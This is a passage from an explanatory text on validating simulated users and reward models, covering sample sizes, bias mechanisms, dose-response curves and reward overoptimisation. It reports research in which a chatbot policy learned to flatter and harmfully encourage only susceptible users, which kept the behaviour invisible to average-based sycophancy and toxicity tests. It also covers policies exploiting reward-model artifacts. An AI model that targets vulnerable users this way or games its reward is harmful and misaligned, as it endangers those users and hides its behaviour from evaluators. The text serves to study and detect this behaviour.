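An exploit may leave most people cold and work very well on a few. Call the susceptible share $p$. If the developers pick one person at random, the chance that the person isn't susceptible is $1-p$. For $n$ people picked independently, the chance that none is susceptible is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of meeting at least one is

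$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2% of people respond that way, the developers need 149 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, they need about 2,995. The study by Zhou and colleagues was large for the field, but with 451 participants it had only a 36% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

Developers can also use the formula when nobody responds. If they test 300 people and find no responders, the susceptible share could still be just under 1%, since at that share a sample of 300 would include no responders 5% of the time. This upper bound is approximately $3/n$. For a service with 100 million users, an upper bound of 1% means that up to a million people could be susceptible. How much the result should change the developers' opinion also depends on what they believed beforehand.

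These figures assume that the developers can recognise a responder. That is reasonable for a striking response, such as a decision to stop taking medication after one conversation, but not for top ratings, which people also give to 30% of plain replies. If 2% of people always give top ratings to flattery and everyone else ignores it, the share of top ratings rises from 30% to 31.4%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power takes about 17,000 people in each group, rather than 149.

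Asking each person for several ratings makes it much easier to identify people whom flattery affects. If ratings were independent, someone unaffected by flattery would have about a six-in-a-million chance of giving all ten flattering replies the top rating. In practice ratings aren't independent, because some people rate everything generously, so each person should also rate ten plain replies. Those ratings help distinguish people who are generous only to flattering replies from people who are generous to everything.

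A susceptible person may also respond on some days and not on others. If the exploit works on them half the time, one conversation with each person will reveal only half of them, and the sample needed to detect a 2% share rises from 149 to 299.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the sample is random. People in crisis are less likely to sign up for a study, and researchers often remove participants who behave oddly. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that a language model judged to be of good quality. To check this filter, one of them labelled 51 conversations by hand. The filter had rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher would have kept. Filtering is sensible for describing typical customers, but it may remove some of the people on whom an exploit works.

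Developers also can't use the simulator to estimate how many such people there are. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which language models gave less varied answers than people did. A simulated population may therefore leave out an unusual minority, or consist entirely of that minority if every simulated user shares the same weakness.

### Rare users can still shape a policy

It is tempting to ignore a weakness that only one person in fifty has, on the grounds that a policy gains little by exploiting it. That would be right if the policy had to treat everyone alike. Say a harmful reply gains $a$ points of reward with a susceptible user and loses $b$ points with anyone else. A policy that can't tell them apart gains on average only if

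$$pa > (1-p)b$$

With $p$ at 2%, $a$ has to be more than 49 times $b$. A policy that can tell susceptible users from others gives the harmful reply only to the susceptible ones, and it gains whenever $a$ is positive, however small $p$ is.

This is why the therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could still single out susceptible users when they were only 2% of the population. The researchers saw little sign that the effect weakened as the fraction shrank. Their labelling rule may have helped, because the top sixteenth of conversations (6.25%) could include every conversation with a susceptible user.

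The chatbot could even identify many susceptible users from the conversation alone. In one variant, half the users were susceptible and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. In another variant, the first message contained only faint clues. The chatbot struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn ones.

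Selective harm of this kind is hard to find with averages. The researchers ran two tests for sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose the 2% figure themselves, so the result is not evidence that one person in fifty would reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble. It does show that if such people exist and something in the conversation identifies them, a policy can learn to exploit them even if they are rare.

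Because the policy is selective, developers may be able to find the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour by comparing its replies to different kinds of simulated user. They can then look for people who fit that cue. If 20% of the people with the cue are susceptible, a sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible person, whereas a random sample would need 149 people. This works only if the cue also predicts susceptibility in real people. In the variant where susceptible simulated users liked red and the others liked blue, colour preference wouldn't predict susceptibility in real people, and a chatbot trained that way would encourage anyone who likes red, whether or not they were susceptible.

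### Counting vulnerable users

For most exploits, nobody knows what share of people is susceptible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for some groups that may be especially vulnerable to a flattering chatbot. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15% send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

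At a rate of 0.07%, a random sample would need about 4,280 users for a 95% chance of including one with signs of psychosis or mania. Yet Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives a total of more than 800 million weekly users, so that rate means at least 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, which would mean at least 630,000 people if the share had stayed the same. An exploit that worked on a tenth of those 630,000 would affect 63,000 people a week. A study would need about 42,800 random users for a 95% chance of including one of them.

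OpenAI calls the 0.07% an initial estimate and warns that small differences in method can change it a lot because the condition is so rare. If 0.07% of users were ill, a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would flag more healthy people than ill ones. OpenAI also found such signs in only 0.01% of messages, so a developer who sampled messages instead of users would need roughly 30,000 of them for the same 95% chance.

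More importantly, the figure counts people who show signs of illness, not people who got worse because of what the chatbot wrote. Some may have been ill before they used it, and some may get good advice from it. The figure roughly estimates how many people developers should worry about, but it doesn't measure how often people get worse in response to a chatbot.

Hospital records come closer to measuring a response, but they again combine how often the situation arises with how often people respond that way. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there, 28 (0.013%) had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use. In 64% of those cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. The records don't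 show how many patients brought a delusion to a flattering chatbot, so 0.013% isn't the risk for those who did. The 28 would be 1% of that group if it had 2,800 patients, and 10% if it had 280.

Records also miss cases. According to PsyPost, a Danish study searched more than ten million clinical notes, covering nearly 54,000 patients, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. A search like that finds a patient only if the chatbot came up and someone wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, called the cases they found "the tip of the iceberg", according to Neuroscience News. The team stressed that the study doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm.

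Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter. Patients may have been just as susceptible before then but seen fewer replies that affected them. But chatbot use was also growing, and the records cover more months after the release than before it, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the rise was due to flattery.

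## Checking whether the response arises as it does in people

A mechanism-based test checks whether a simulated user responds for the same reasons people do, which a matching response rate doesn't show. If the response reflects a human bias, it should grow, shrink and disappear under the same conditions as the bias does in people. Developers can often take the human data for this comparison from published psychology research, which helps when an exploit is too harmful to try on people.

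### Writing the predictions first

Developers start by naming the human bias that might explain the exploit. They then write down what that bias predicts, before they run any tests. For the praising chatbot, the candidate might be that people give higher ratings to replies that make them feel good about themselves. A rival explanation is that the simulated user is only rewarding the stock phrase "excellent question". The most useful tests are those where the two explanations predict different results:

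| Change to the flattering reply | If users enjoy praise | If the phrase earns the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the user in other words | Gain stays | Gain disappears |
| Say that somebody else asked an excellent question | Gain disappears | Gain stays |
| Tell the user that every reply opens with this praise | Gain shrinks | Gain stays |
| Add a typing error to the last paragraph | No change | No change |

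Both explanations can be partly right, in which case praising the user in other words would leave part of the gain.

The middle column is a guess about how people respond until someone has data. Most of these changes are harmless, so developers can test them on human raters if nobody has published the results.

### Positive and negative controls

Developers also need to know whether the simulated user responds to this kind of influence. They can check with a positive control, which is an influence already known to work on people. If a simulated shopper ignores every sales trick that works on real shoppers, the fact that it ignores a new trick doesn't show that real shoppers would too.

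*SusBench* offers positive controls for manipulative interface design. Its researchers added 123 manipulative designs to pages on 55 live consumer websites, then watched 29 people and five AI agents carry out tasks. Most of the people didn't realise the researchers had added anything. Both people and agents avoided three kinds of design less than half the time: pre-ticked options, confusing wording such as double negatives, and hidden costs or conditions. Both avoided four other kinds more than 85% of the time, including fake reviews and messages that try to shame users into accepting an offer.

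A simulated shopper should fall for the tricks that work on people and mostly resist the ones that don't. Developers need to test both kinds, because a simulator that falls for everything would pass any test made up only of tricks that work.

Passing still doesn't show that the simulator responded for the same reason people did. A person may miss a ticked box because they are in a hurry, and an agent may leave it ticked because its instructions don't mention it. Developers could add a page before payment that lists every extra charge. If people then go back and untick the box but the agent pays anyway, they left it ticked for different reasons. The human rates are also rough because they come from only 29 people.

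A negative control is a change that people ignore, such as a typing error or a new label for the same option. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral judgments changed when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". It is hard to see why the new labels would change a person's mind about right and wrong. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments don't hold up.

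Negative controls also help developers interpret the size of an effect. Suppose praise raises the simulated user's rate of top ratings by 60 percentage points, while typing errors and new labels change it by at most two. Praise then clearly has an effect of its own. If those trivial changes moved the rate by 40 points, the response to praise might just reflect an erratic simulator.

### A human bias made stronger, and one that people seem to lack

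*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with language models in three studies and looks for the origin of the models' biases in a fourth. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the design. The first study used a representative US sample of 285 people and four models that have since been superseded (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct). The people and the models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. They also answered nine collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

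In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than people. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. It is widespread in people. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* found that people judged violations by omission less harshly than violations by action in every moral domain tested, including theft, littering and euthanasia. The models usually endorsed inaction, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

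So far this looks like an amplified human tendency, but the results on collective action problems make that less clear. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people.

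A developer who tested only the problems where altruism required action would have found that the models closely matched people. The other problems show that the models' choices depended heavily on whether altruism required action, which made little difference to people. The models' preference for inaction therefore exaggerates a human tendency in the moral dilemmas but has no clear human counterpart in the collective action problems.

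Someone who always answers "no" can look as if they prefer inaction, so the researchers also had to separate a bias towards "no" from a preference for inaction. In the second study, with 474 new participants, they reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call and not help. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way.

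In the third study, 491 people responded to everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The omission bias appeared again in both the second and third studies, which Cheung and colleagues had preregistered, recording their plans before they collected the data.

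The researchers describe the yes-no bias as one that hasn't been found in people. The models' figures are two to seven times the human one, but the small human difference might be noise, so the ratio may not mean that the models exaggerate a human tendency. The direction of the bias also matters. If people lean slightly towards "yes" and the models lean towards "no", scaling up the human bias can't reproduce the models' bias.

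### Taking a "no" apart

Other research suggests that people and models do lean in opposite directions when they can answer only yes or no. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), five models played survey respondents with assigned traits such as age and political views. They judged 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", either on a scale from 0 to 10 or by answering yes or no. Support was 74.5% on the scale, counting any answer above the midpoint as support, but only 60.7% with yes or no. Lu and colleagues contrast this with a survey of Honduran households, in which people were 13% more likely to answer "yes" when they had only two options. The comparison is loose because the human survey took place in one country and asked different questions.

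The models' support also fell when 1 and 0 replaced "yes" and "no", so the words can't explain the whole drop. But the words had a large effect in a second task, where the models judged the tone of news headlines. The models classified 23.2% as positive when "yes" meant positive, and 59.3% when "no" did.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. It found that models leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. A developer who asks a simulated user "Was this reply helpful?" should therefore be careful about treating a low score as a sign of a demanding user.

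*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) follows up on Cheung and colleagues' work by separating the possible causes of the bias in newer models. Huang ran 1.35 million trials of 20 moral dilemmas on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In an ordinary yes-no question, a model might respond to the word "yes" itself, to its position, which is usually first, or to the approval it expresses.

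To separate them, Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first in some versions and "no" first in others. Let $d$ be the chance that the model endorses a course when this takes a "yes", minus the chance when it takes a "no". Call it $d_{\text{yes first}}$ or $d_{\text{no first}}$ according to the printed order. Then

$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

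With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. Adding them gives −0.91 when "yes" came first, and subtracting the second from the first gives −0.49 when "no" did. The model was thus much less likely to endorse a course if that took a "yes", especially a "yes" printed first. (Huang flags the Sonnet 4.5 data as incomplete.)

Huang tested for a preference for approving itself by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, including A and B, and varying their meaning and order. Sonnet 4.5's preference for approving was then close to zero (+0.04), so its bias came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a strong preference for approving with neutral labels (+0.42), even though switching between "approve" and "oppose" in the ordinary yes-no format hardly changed its verdicts (−0.08).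 A developer who only reversed the question would therefore have missed Luna's preference and rejected Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5's response looks like a simulator artifact, at least at that size. Luna's preference for approving resembles the human tendency to agree, so that tendency is a candidate to test. Huang didn't measure the effect in people and warns that it may have nothing to do with pleasing the user.

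The study also shows why a control can fail to produce an effect. In Huang's model, the chance of endorsing a course under each of two wordings is

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours the course, $m$ is how far the wording pushes it, $s$ is how gradually it moves from rejecting to endorsing, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose $m$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1. If the model leans neither way ($\theta = 0$), switching the wording changes the chance of endorsement from 12% to 88%. If it strongly favours the course ($\theta = 0.8$), the chance is above 99% with either wording.

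A simulated user that gives top ratings to nearly every plain reply could look immune to praise because its ratings have no room to rise. Developers should run their controls on replies that it rates highly only some of the time. Two of the models Huang tested showed almost no overall effect, for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini was robust, because it hardly responded to wording even though it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the analysis found that its preferences for the word "no" and for the option printed first partly cancelled each other out.

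Huang then had models state their decisions in their own words, and a separate model classified each statement. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. Developers can likewise let the simulated user react in words and have another model turn the reaction into a rating. If the exploit's gain disappears, the gain depended on the answer format.

### Where a model's bias comes from

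In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the two biases came from. The first had only been pretrained, meaning it had learned to continue text. The second was the chatbot version, fine-tuned (trained further) to behave like an assistant. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases and that the other two did not. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames training based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

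This gives a second reason to doubt that the models' omission bias is just a stronger version of the human one. If the models had absorbed it from human writing, the pretrained version should show at least some of it. A chatbot might instead have learned to avoid recommending anything drastic because raters preferred cautious answers. Its answers would then be biased in the same direction as people's, but for a different reason.

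In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found evidence for the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers. They trained each of the four combinations three times and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, the reverse of what we would expect if fine-tuning determined the biases.

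The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues asked which stage of training better explains a model's pattern of biases, while Cheung and colleagues asked at which stage two particular biases appear. Biases can appear during fine-tuning even if pretraining largely determines which ones appear. One score in Itzhak and colleagues' study measures how much a model's prior beliefs sway its judgment of valid arguments, on a scale from −1 to 1. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero for both models (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). In the versions their developers had fine-tuned, it was −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out or modifies.

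The two studies still conflict on whether fine-tuning creates a bias or reveals one. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases in only one family of models, so their comparison can't show how the same chatbot training would have affected a different pretrained model. The pretraining study fine-tuned small models on instruction data, which may affect biases differently from a company's full chatbot training. Giving several pretrained models the same full chatbot training and then measuring omission bias would help settle the question.

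A bias that appears only after chatbot training is more likely to be an artifact. This evidence is not conclusive, because a pretrained model often answers direct questions erratically, and enough noise can hide a bias that it does have.

### Adding mental load

Mental load is a good test because people tend to rely more on intuition when their attention is taken up. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people talked to a chatbot and then made a choice. Some first answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare invented artists whose fees and number of shows were defined in terms of one another, and remember the details of the last one.

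One choice involved 100 people stranded in a tunnel. One group of participants could save 25 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another group read about the same plans in terms of deaths. Only the description changed, so a difference between the groups' choices is a framing effect. The researchers measured it with Cohen's $h$, which is 0 when two percentages are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%.

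The framing effect in people was 0.21 after the easy conversation and 0.73 after the hard one. Load also strengthened the effect of an environmental message on people's choice between a car and public transport, from 0.23 to 0.57. Load had no clear effect on a third kind of framing or on status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one already has.

The researchers then gave models the participants' details and conversations and had them make the same choices. They told GPT-4.1 only that it was a participant in a study. Its framing effect in the tunnel problem rose with load, from 1.77 to 2.45. The effect changed in the same direction as in people but started much higher. In the transport problem, its effect fell slightly, from 2.22 to 1.98.

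The researchers ranked the biases in all six choices by how much load changed them, then compared each model's ranking with people's. The correlation was negative for four of seven models with the minimal prompt, and for five when the prompt asked for natural, everyday human answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.60 with either prompt. Six choices are too few to establish much, and none of these correlations reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

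According to the abstract, the models reproduced the way load affects the biases, but according to the results section, they struggled to do so without explicit instructions. GPT-4.1's correlation rose to 0.77 when it was prompted to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". The same prompt also gave it a bias in five of the six cases where people had shown none. A developer who uses such a prompt builds the weakness into the simulator, so finding a policy that exploits that weakness reveals little about people.

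*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), by the same researchers, reaches a more favourable conclusion, reporting that models reproduced human biases "with precision". It isn't independent evidence, because it covers the 1,100 people from the same experiment who took the status quo tests. GPT-4.1 got a perfect score for showing a statistically significant bias in the same cases as people, with three choices under two levels of load, but the score doesn't measure the size of the bias.

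In the published choice rates, people seem to show a strong status quo bias after the easy conversation. Of those who held a moderate-risk investment, 74% kept it, while only 22% of those who held a high-risk investment switched to the moderate-risk one. Yet the paper reports an effect of 0.09 and concludes that there was no bias. That figure matches a comparison between the 74% who kept the moderate-risk investment and the 78% who kept the high-risk one, which would come to zero even if everybody always kept what they had. GPT-4.1's apparent success in showing no bias on this task may therefore be a failure to match people.

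The researchers also replaced participants' replies in the conversations with random text, and the models' predictions got only slightly worse. The models were therefore predicting what people generally do in such tasks and making little use of what each person had said. A simulator like this might get the average roughly right but miss who responds and when, and a policy that adapts to each user will depend on those details.

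### Too many biases to choose from

Psychologists have catalogued more than 200 cognitive biases, so a developer who looks for one after seeing an exploit will nearly always find a candidate. For example, the developer could say that the tildes raised ratings because they look like an official seal and people defer to authority, or because they make the reply look finished and people like things to be complete. If ratings had fallen instead, the developer could say that people distrust anything unfamiliar.

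A match between a human bias and the test results is stronger evidence if the developer named the bias before running the tests. Suppose a developer tests four changes, each of which can make the response grow, shrink or stay the same. If the three results are equally likely, predictions based on a bias unrelated to the exploit have a 1-in-81 chance of all being correct. Four correct predictions are therefore good evidence if the developer named the bias beforehand, but a developer who runs the tests first and then searches through 200 biases can expect two or three to fit by luck. These numbers are only rough, because real predictions are neither independent nor equally likely.

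Preregistration is the standard remedy. Before running the tests, the developers record the bias, the changes and the predicted results, with a date. They can still explore the data afterwards, but they need new tests to check any new explanation they find there. The predictions should include some cases where the bias grows and some where it shrinks, because a simulator that responds to nothing would confirm every prediction of "no change".

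A prediction recorded in advance can still be wrong about people. Pilli and Nallur preregistered the prediction that mental load would strengthen status quo bias, but in their participants it didn't. The bias showed no consistent increase across the three tasks. In the investment task, the share who kept the moderate-risk investment exceeded the share who switched to it by 52 percentage points after the easy conversation and 59 after the hard one, but in the other two tasks the gap shrank slightly. A developer who took the prediction from theory without checking it on people would have penalized a simulator for behaving as people do.

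### What "same mechanism" has to mean

Developers would have no use for a strict test that says a simulated user shares a human bias only if the same inner process produces it. Such a test would class almost every response as an artifact and fail even a simulator that predicted people perfectly. For example, long conversations don't tire a language model as they tire a person, and nobody knows whether praise pleases it.

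On a looser reading, the response arises as it does in people if whatever strengthens, weakens or removes it in people does the same in the simulator. This is enough for prediction. The same standard applies in the definition of an artifact, where a "comparable" reason means one that makes the response depend on the same conditions.

Developers can test only some conditions, which weakens this reading. Two different processes can produce the same results on every test so far and different results on the next one. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that their models may have been matching patterns from training data, because the choice problems they used appear so widely. A model trained on hundreds of discussions of a famous problem can reproduce the human answer and then respond differently to an unfamiliar problem. Cheung and colleagues partly guard against this by using everyday dilemmas, although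 a model's training data may include similar forum posts too.

Training makes the problem worse because it can push the policy towards absurd praise, where the simulated user and people may no longer respond alike. As with the frequency-based test, developers should test with the kind of reply that the trained policy produces. Examining the simulator's internal features can also help. If its response to praise uses the same features as its response to one stock phrase, there is less reason to expect a human-like response to untested praise.

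People may not all respond through the same mechanism either. One person might rate a flattering reply highly because they enjoyed the praise, and another because it would feel rude not to. Telling users that the praise is automatic might stop the first person from giving a higher rating but have no effect on the second. If half the raters are of each kind, the average rating gain from flattery would halve. A simulated user whose gain also halved would match that average without responding like either kind of person.

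## Measuring how far a real tendency has been exaggerated

How much a simulated user exaggerates people's response to praise usually depends on how much praise there is. One compliment may please both people and the simulated user, while a reply that consists mostly of compliments may please only the simulated user. In that case, the simulated user's response reflects a real tendency when there is a little praise but is an artifact when there is a lot. Developers need to know what happens when there is a lot of praise, because training tends to push a policy there.

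### Drawing the two curves

To find where a simulated user's ratings diverge from people's, developers write several versions of the same replies, with increasing amounts of praise and everything else as similar as possible. The versions should range from plain replies to replies with as much praise as the trained policy reached, and a few should have amounts that people meet in ordinary conversation. People and the simulated user rate every version, and the developers plot both sets of ratings against the amount of praise. The curves diverge at the lowest amount where the gap between them is too large to be sampling error.

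Suppose $x$ is the amount of praise, and the ratings change from those of a plain reply by

$$S(x) = 2x \quad \text{(simulated user)}, \qquad H(x) = 2x - \frac{x^2}{2} \quad \text{(people)}$$

The last column below is the transfer ratio, the exploit's effect on people divided by its effect on the simulated user. In this example it equals $1 - x/4$.

| Amount of praise | Simulated user | People | Transfer ratio |
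|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | −2.5 | −0.25 |

Both curves start with a slope of 2. The human curve then flattens, peaks at $x = 2$ and drops below zero after $x = 4$, where people would rather have the plain reply. The simulated user's ratings never fall, so nothing in training stops the policy from adding more praise. A policy pushed to $x = 5$ scores 10 on the simulator and −2.5 with people.

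Those 10 points are part exaggeration and part artifact. The simulated user gives 4 of them for praise up to $x = 2$, which also raises people's ratings, but by only 2 points. It gives the other 6 for further praise, which lowers people's ratings.

A test at a single strength can mislead developers in either direction. At $x = 0.5$ the simulated user looks nearly accurate. At $x = 4$ people show no effect, so a developer who tested only that strength would call the whole response an artifact and miss that moderate praise works on people.

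Small gaps are also hard to detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and 100 people rate each version, the 95% confidence interval for the human effect is about ±0.55. The gap between the curves is $x^2/2$, so the developers would easily see the 2-point gap at $x = 2$, might miss the 0.5-point gap at $x = 1$, and would almost certainly miss the 0.125-point gap at $x = 0.5$.

An average curve can hide large differences between people. Suppose half of them respond to praise exactly as the simulated user does ($2x$), while the ratings of the other half follow $2x - x^2$. The average is the same human curve as before. But at $x = 5$, the first half rates the reply 10 points higher than one without praise, and the second half rates it 15 points lower. A policy that could distinguish the two groups would give its heaviest praise to the people who respond well to it. Developers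 can detect these differences if each person rates replies with several strengths of praise.

Language models tend to overstate effects, so some researchers propose using them only to rank options, as Hullman and colleagues describe. Ranking works if the simulator overstates every effect by the same factor. It fails in the example, where the simulated user ranks $x = 5$ highest and people rank it lowest. Hullman and colleagues warn more generally that a simulated ranking is coarser than it looks, and that researchers can learn how much coarser only by comparing it with human data.

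### A curve measured in people

Human curves of this shape exist. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activations at a strength they choose, to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). Before the main experiment, 297 people confirmed that the steps increased evenly and that the chatbot stayed coherent, so incoherence can't explain why people disliked the strongest version.

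In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Participants found the moderately warm version (+0.5) the most engaging, and the warmest version (+1) less so. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth of about 0.28 on the same scale. Adding some warmth to such a model could therefore make it more appealing, so a simulated user would be right to reward that change but wrong to keep rewarding added warmth all the way to +1.

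How responses changed with warmth depended on what the researchers measured. Attachment to the chatbot also peaked at moderate warmth, but people's belief that AI is conscious kept rising with each increase in warmth. Users rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. Developers therefore need to measure in people the same outcome that the simulated user's score is meant to represent.

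The timing of the ratings matters too. On a 100-point scale, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A simulated user fitted to first conversations could predict those ratings perfectly and still overstate the appeal of warmth after a month by a factor of nearly three.

### How far training can push a policy

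Developers can also plot ratings against how far training has moved the policy, without knowing which feature the policy is exploiting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a policy against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

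In one of their methods, best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ replies and the small reward model picks its favourite. The score from the large model followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy's output differs from its initial output. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1/2$ the formula gives the human curve from the worked example. The small reward model's own score kept rising. With reinforcement learning the formula was slightly different, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, but the score again rose and then fell.

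Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000. This suggests that developers can sometimes predict the decline from results under milder optimisation. But comparing training methods by $d$ can mislead, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain.

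The decline also shows that the small models' errors were more than random noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. On average, each extra point of score then comes with

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real, however high the score goes. Noise of this kind makes the reward model overstate gains by a constant factor, which developers could correct by rescaling. It can't explain a true score that falls while the reward model's score rises.

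More human data lets developers push a policy further, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and may do harm. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, and so raises the best achievable gain by only about 11%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but those also used a reward model in place of people. A model may not tire of flattery at the same point as a person does.

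### Five features judged by people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared four reward models with people on five features: lists, flattery, extra length, jargon and vagueness. They tested each feature at one strength, using 100 pairs of answers made with the double-rewrite method. One answer in each pair had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often people and the models chose the answer with more of the feature.

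| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | about 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly lower than people |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | roughly 15% | about 61% |

The human figure for vagueness is an estimate based on the average gap between people and models, which was 20.5 points across the five features.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models clearly favored these features overall, while people slightly disfavored them.

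These averages combine different cases. For lists, the models matched people, so there was no exaggeration to correct. For length and vagueness, people usually chose the shorter and more specific answer, while the models usually chose the longer and vaguer one. Exaggerating a human preference would not reverse its direction, so these responses look like artifacts.

Jargon is less clear-cut. The models chose the answer with jargon slightly less than half the time, so they hadn't reversed people's dislike of jargon, but they had lost nearly all of it. Their training data may explain why. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked that answer 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in ordinary answers occur alongside other things that raters care about. For example, an answer full of technical terms may also be more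 expert. The models could have learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality, much as the tilde chatbot's simulated user did with tildes.

The same explanation works less well for length and vagueness. In the training sample, the link between these features and human choices was about the same as in the controlled pairs, so the labels don't seem to have favoured either feature.

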